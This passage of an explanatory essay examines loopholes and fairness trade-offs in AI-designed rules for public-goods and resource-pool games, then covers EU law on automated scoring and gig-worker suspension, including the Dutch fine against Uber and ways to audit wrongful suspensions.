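The formula shows how long that takes. The method always punishes detected defection in the first three periods. For a player who never changes, the chance in the nth period of the game, from the fourth period on, is

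p = 1 / (n − 2)

In the public goods game that Tang and colleagues tested, a defector gains 0.4 per period and can lose 2.8 to four punishers. The expected fine is smaller than the gain from the tenth period on, but the early fines are so large that a persistent defector comes out ahead only after about 45 periods, so the loophole is serious only in long games. A designer could close it by never letting the chance of punishment fall below 15%, but the rule would then keep fining people who cannot contribute.

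People who have little to contribute may face large fines even though the method adjusts fines to the severity of the defection. When Tang and colleagues allowed partial contributions, a player who gave 0.2 of a coin still received 70% of the fine for giving nothing. A player who had only 0.2 of a coin would therefore be fined heavily for giving all of it.

In the pool game, exclusion also protects the pool, so a planner cannot simply stop excluding players. If one player keeps 50 units every round, the other three must return 95.2% of their offers and can keep only 2.4 units each. A better response to a player who won't change is a small, steady offer. If that player is offered 10 units a round, the others can keep 15.7 each, more than the 14.3 they would keep if that player cooperated.

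That offer is also less than a cooperator earns, so it doesn't reward holding out. But a milder penalty has to last longer to deter defection. With a 95% chance of continuation, a player limited to 10 units a round would take twelve rounds to lose as much as they gained by defecting. A player who received nothing would take three. Ten units would also still be too little for the player who needs 20.

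### A rule that people can be told

A designer can also replace the trained planner with a written rule. The interpolating rule did about as well as the first planner, and players preferred it to the second planner, although the second planner earned more. Members give up some surplus but get a decision they can check and dispute. Koster and colleagues suggest that learned rules could help human policymakers in this way without replacing them.

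Publishing a formula also makes its loopholes easier to find. The interpolating rule makes equal offers whenever the pool is full, regardless of who filled it. If the other three players return 40 units each, the fourth needs to return only 23 to bring the pool back to 200. As long as the others keep returning 40, the fourth can keep 27 units a round while they each keep 10. Returning nothing would earn the fourth player less, about 20 units a round on average.

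The experiments don't show how often people would do this, because players read only a short description of the rule, not the formula. A new test could give players the exact formula and a calculator, and pay them for finding ways to earn more than the rest of their group. The planner should go through the same test, since people may discover a loophole by trial and error even if nobody can read it.

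Closing this loophole brings back the original problem. If the planner reduces offers to anyone who returns less than 71.4% from a full pool, it will penalize both the player who returns 23 units by choice and the one who returns 30 because they need the other 20. The written rule would have to allow for players' needs and include a way to check them, and each addition would make it harder to explain.

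### EU rules on scoring and suspending people

When a rule governs real people, the law limits which of these trade-offs a designer can make. In the European Union, the AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies when the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to harmful treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

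A planner that cuts someone's share of a pool because of what they returned to it probably avoids the first condition, unless a landlord or lender then uses the score. The second condition is a greater risk. Permanent exclusion after one missed deadline looks disproportionate, as does punishing someone for an illness, although courts would have to decide each case.

The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Replacing a trained planner with a formula might therefore exempt the rule from the ban. The other legal duties would still apply, because they depend on how an automated decision affects a person.

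The main new law for people who find work through apps is the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024. Under it, platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Workers can also contest significant decisions and have a human review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

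The directive also requires a human to decide on other measures that do equivalent harm. This matters because a platform can exclude someone without closing their account, just as the pool-game planner excludes people by offering them less than 1 unit. The platform must also give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four missed it. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which are listed in the keywords of Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark,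 still had no published draft the day before the deadline.

The delay weakens workers' position because a directive generally creates no duties for private companies until a country puts it into national law. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies directly in every member state and already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

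In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under that regulation for unlawful automated decisions and for giving drivers too little information, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The case covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's system could automatically suspend drivers suspected of fraud or rated too low by customers. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers "were deactivated without warning" and that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

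Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes an Uber spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. The authority's findings end in 2022, so both sides could be right about different periods. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed, so the outcome could still change.

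Fraud and low ratings call for different procedures. A platform may have good reason to block a driver suspected of fraud at once and hold a hearing afterwards. A low average rating builds up over many trips, so there is time for a warning and a hearing while the driver keeps working. An appeal should also examine whether the driver could have done anything about the rating, since customers may be reacting to traffic, an app failure or the driver's accent.

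Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. This is a clearer case of a system failing to distinguish people who could not work from people who would not.

A successful appeal can also come too late. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, traces the Uber case to a collective complaint that CNIL received in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine came six years later. Someone who depends on the income needs a decision within days, and interim pay or continued access to work until then. A platform should therefore record how long each appeal takes and how much the person loses while waiting.

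Appeals alone can't show how often a system is wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. This suggests a serious problem, but workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and some people who were wrongly deactivated may never have contested the decision.

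Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 50 win. The share of wrongful suspensions could be from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of the 900 who did not appeal were wrongly suspended. To narrow this range, the platform should have independent reviewers examine a random sample of all suspensions, including uncontested ones, and report the results separately for groups such as people with disabilities or irregular internet access.

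The platform should test the human reviewers too. If they approve every suspension the software recommends, the software may be accurate, or the reviewers may be approving cases without checking them. The platform can find out by adding invented cases in which suspension would plainly be wrong, such as a driver whose low ratings all date from an app failure, and counting how many of these suspensions the reviewers reject. Reviewers also need enough time for each case and the authority to overrule the software.
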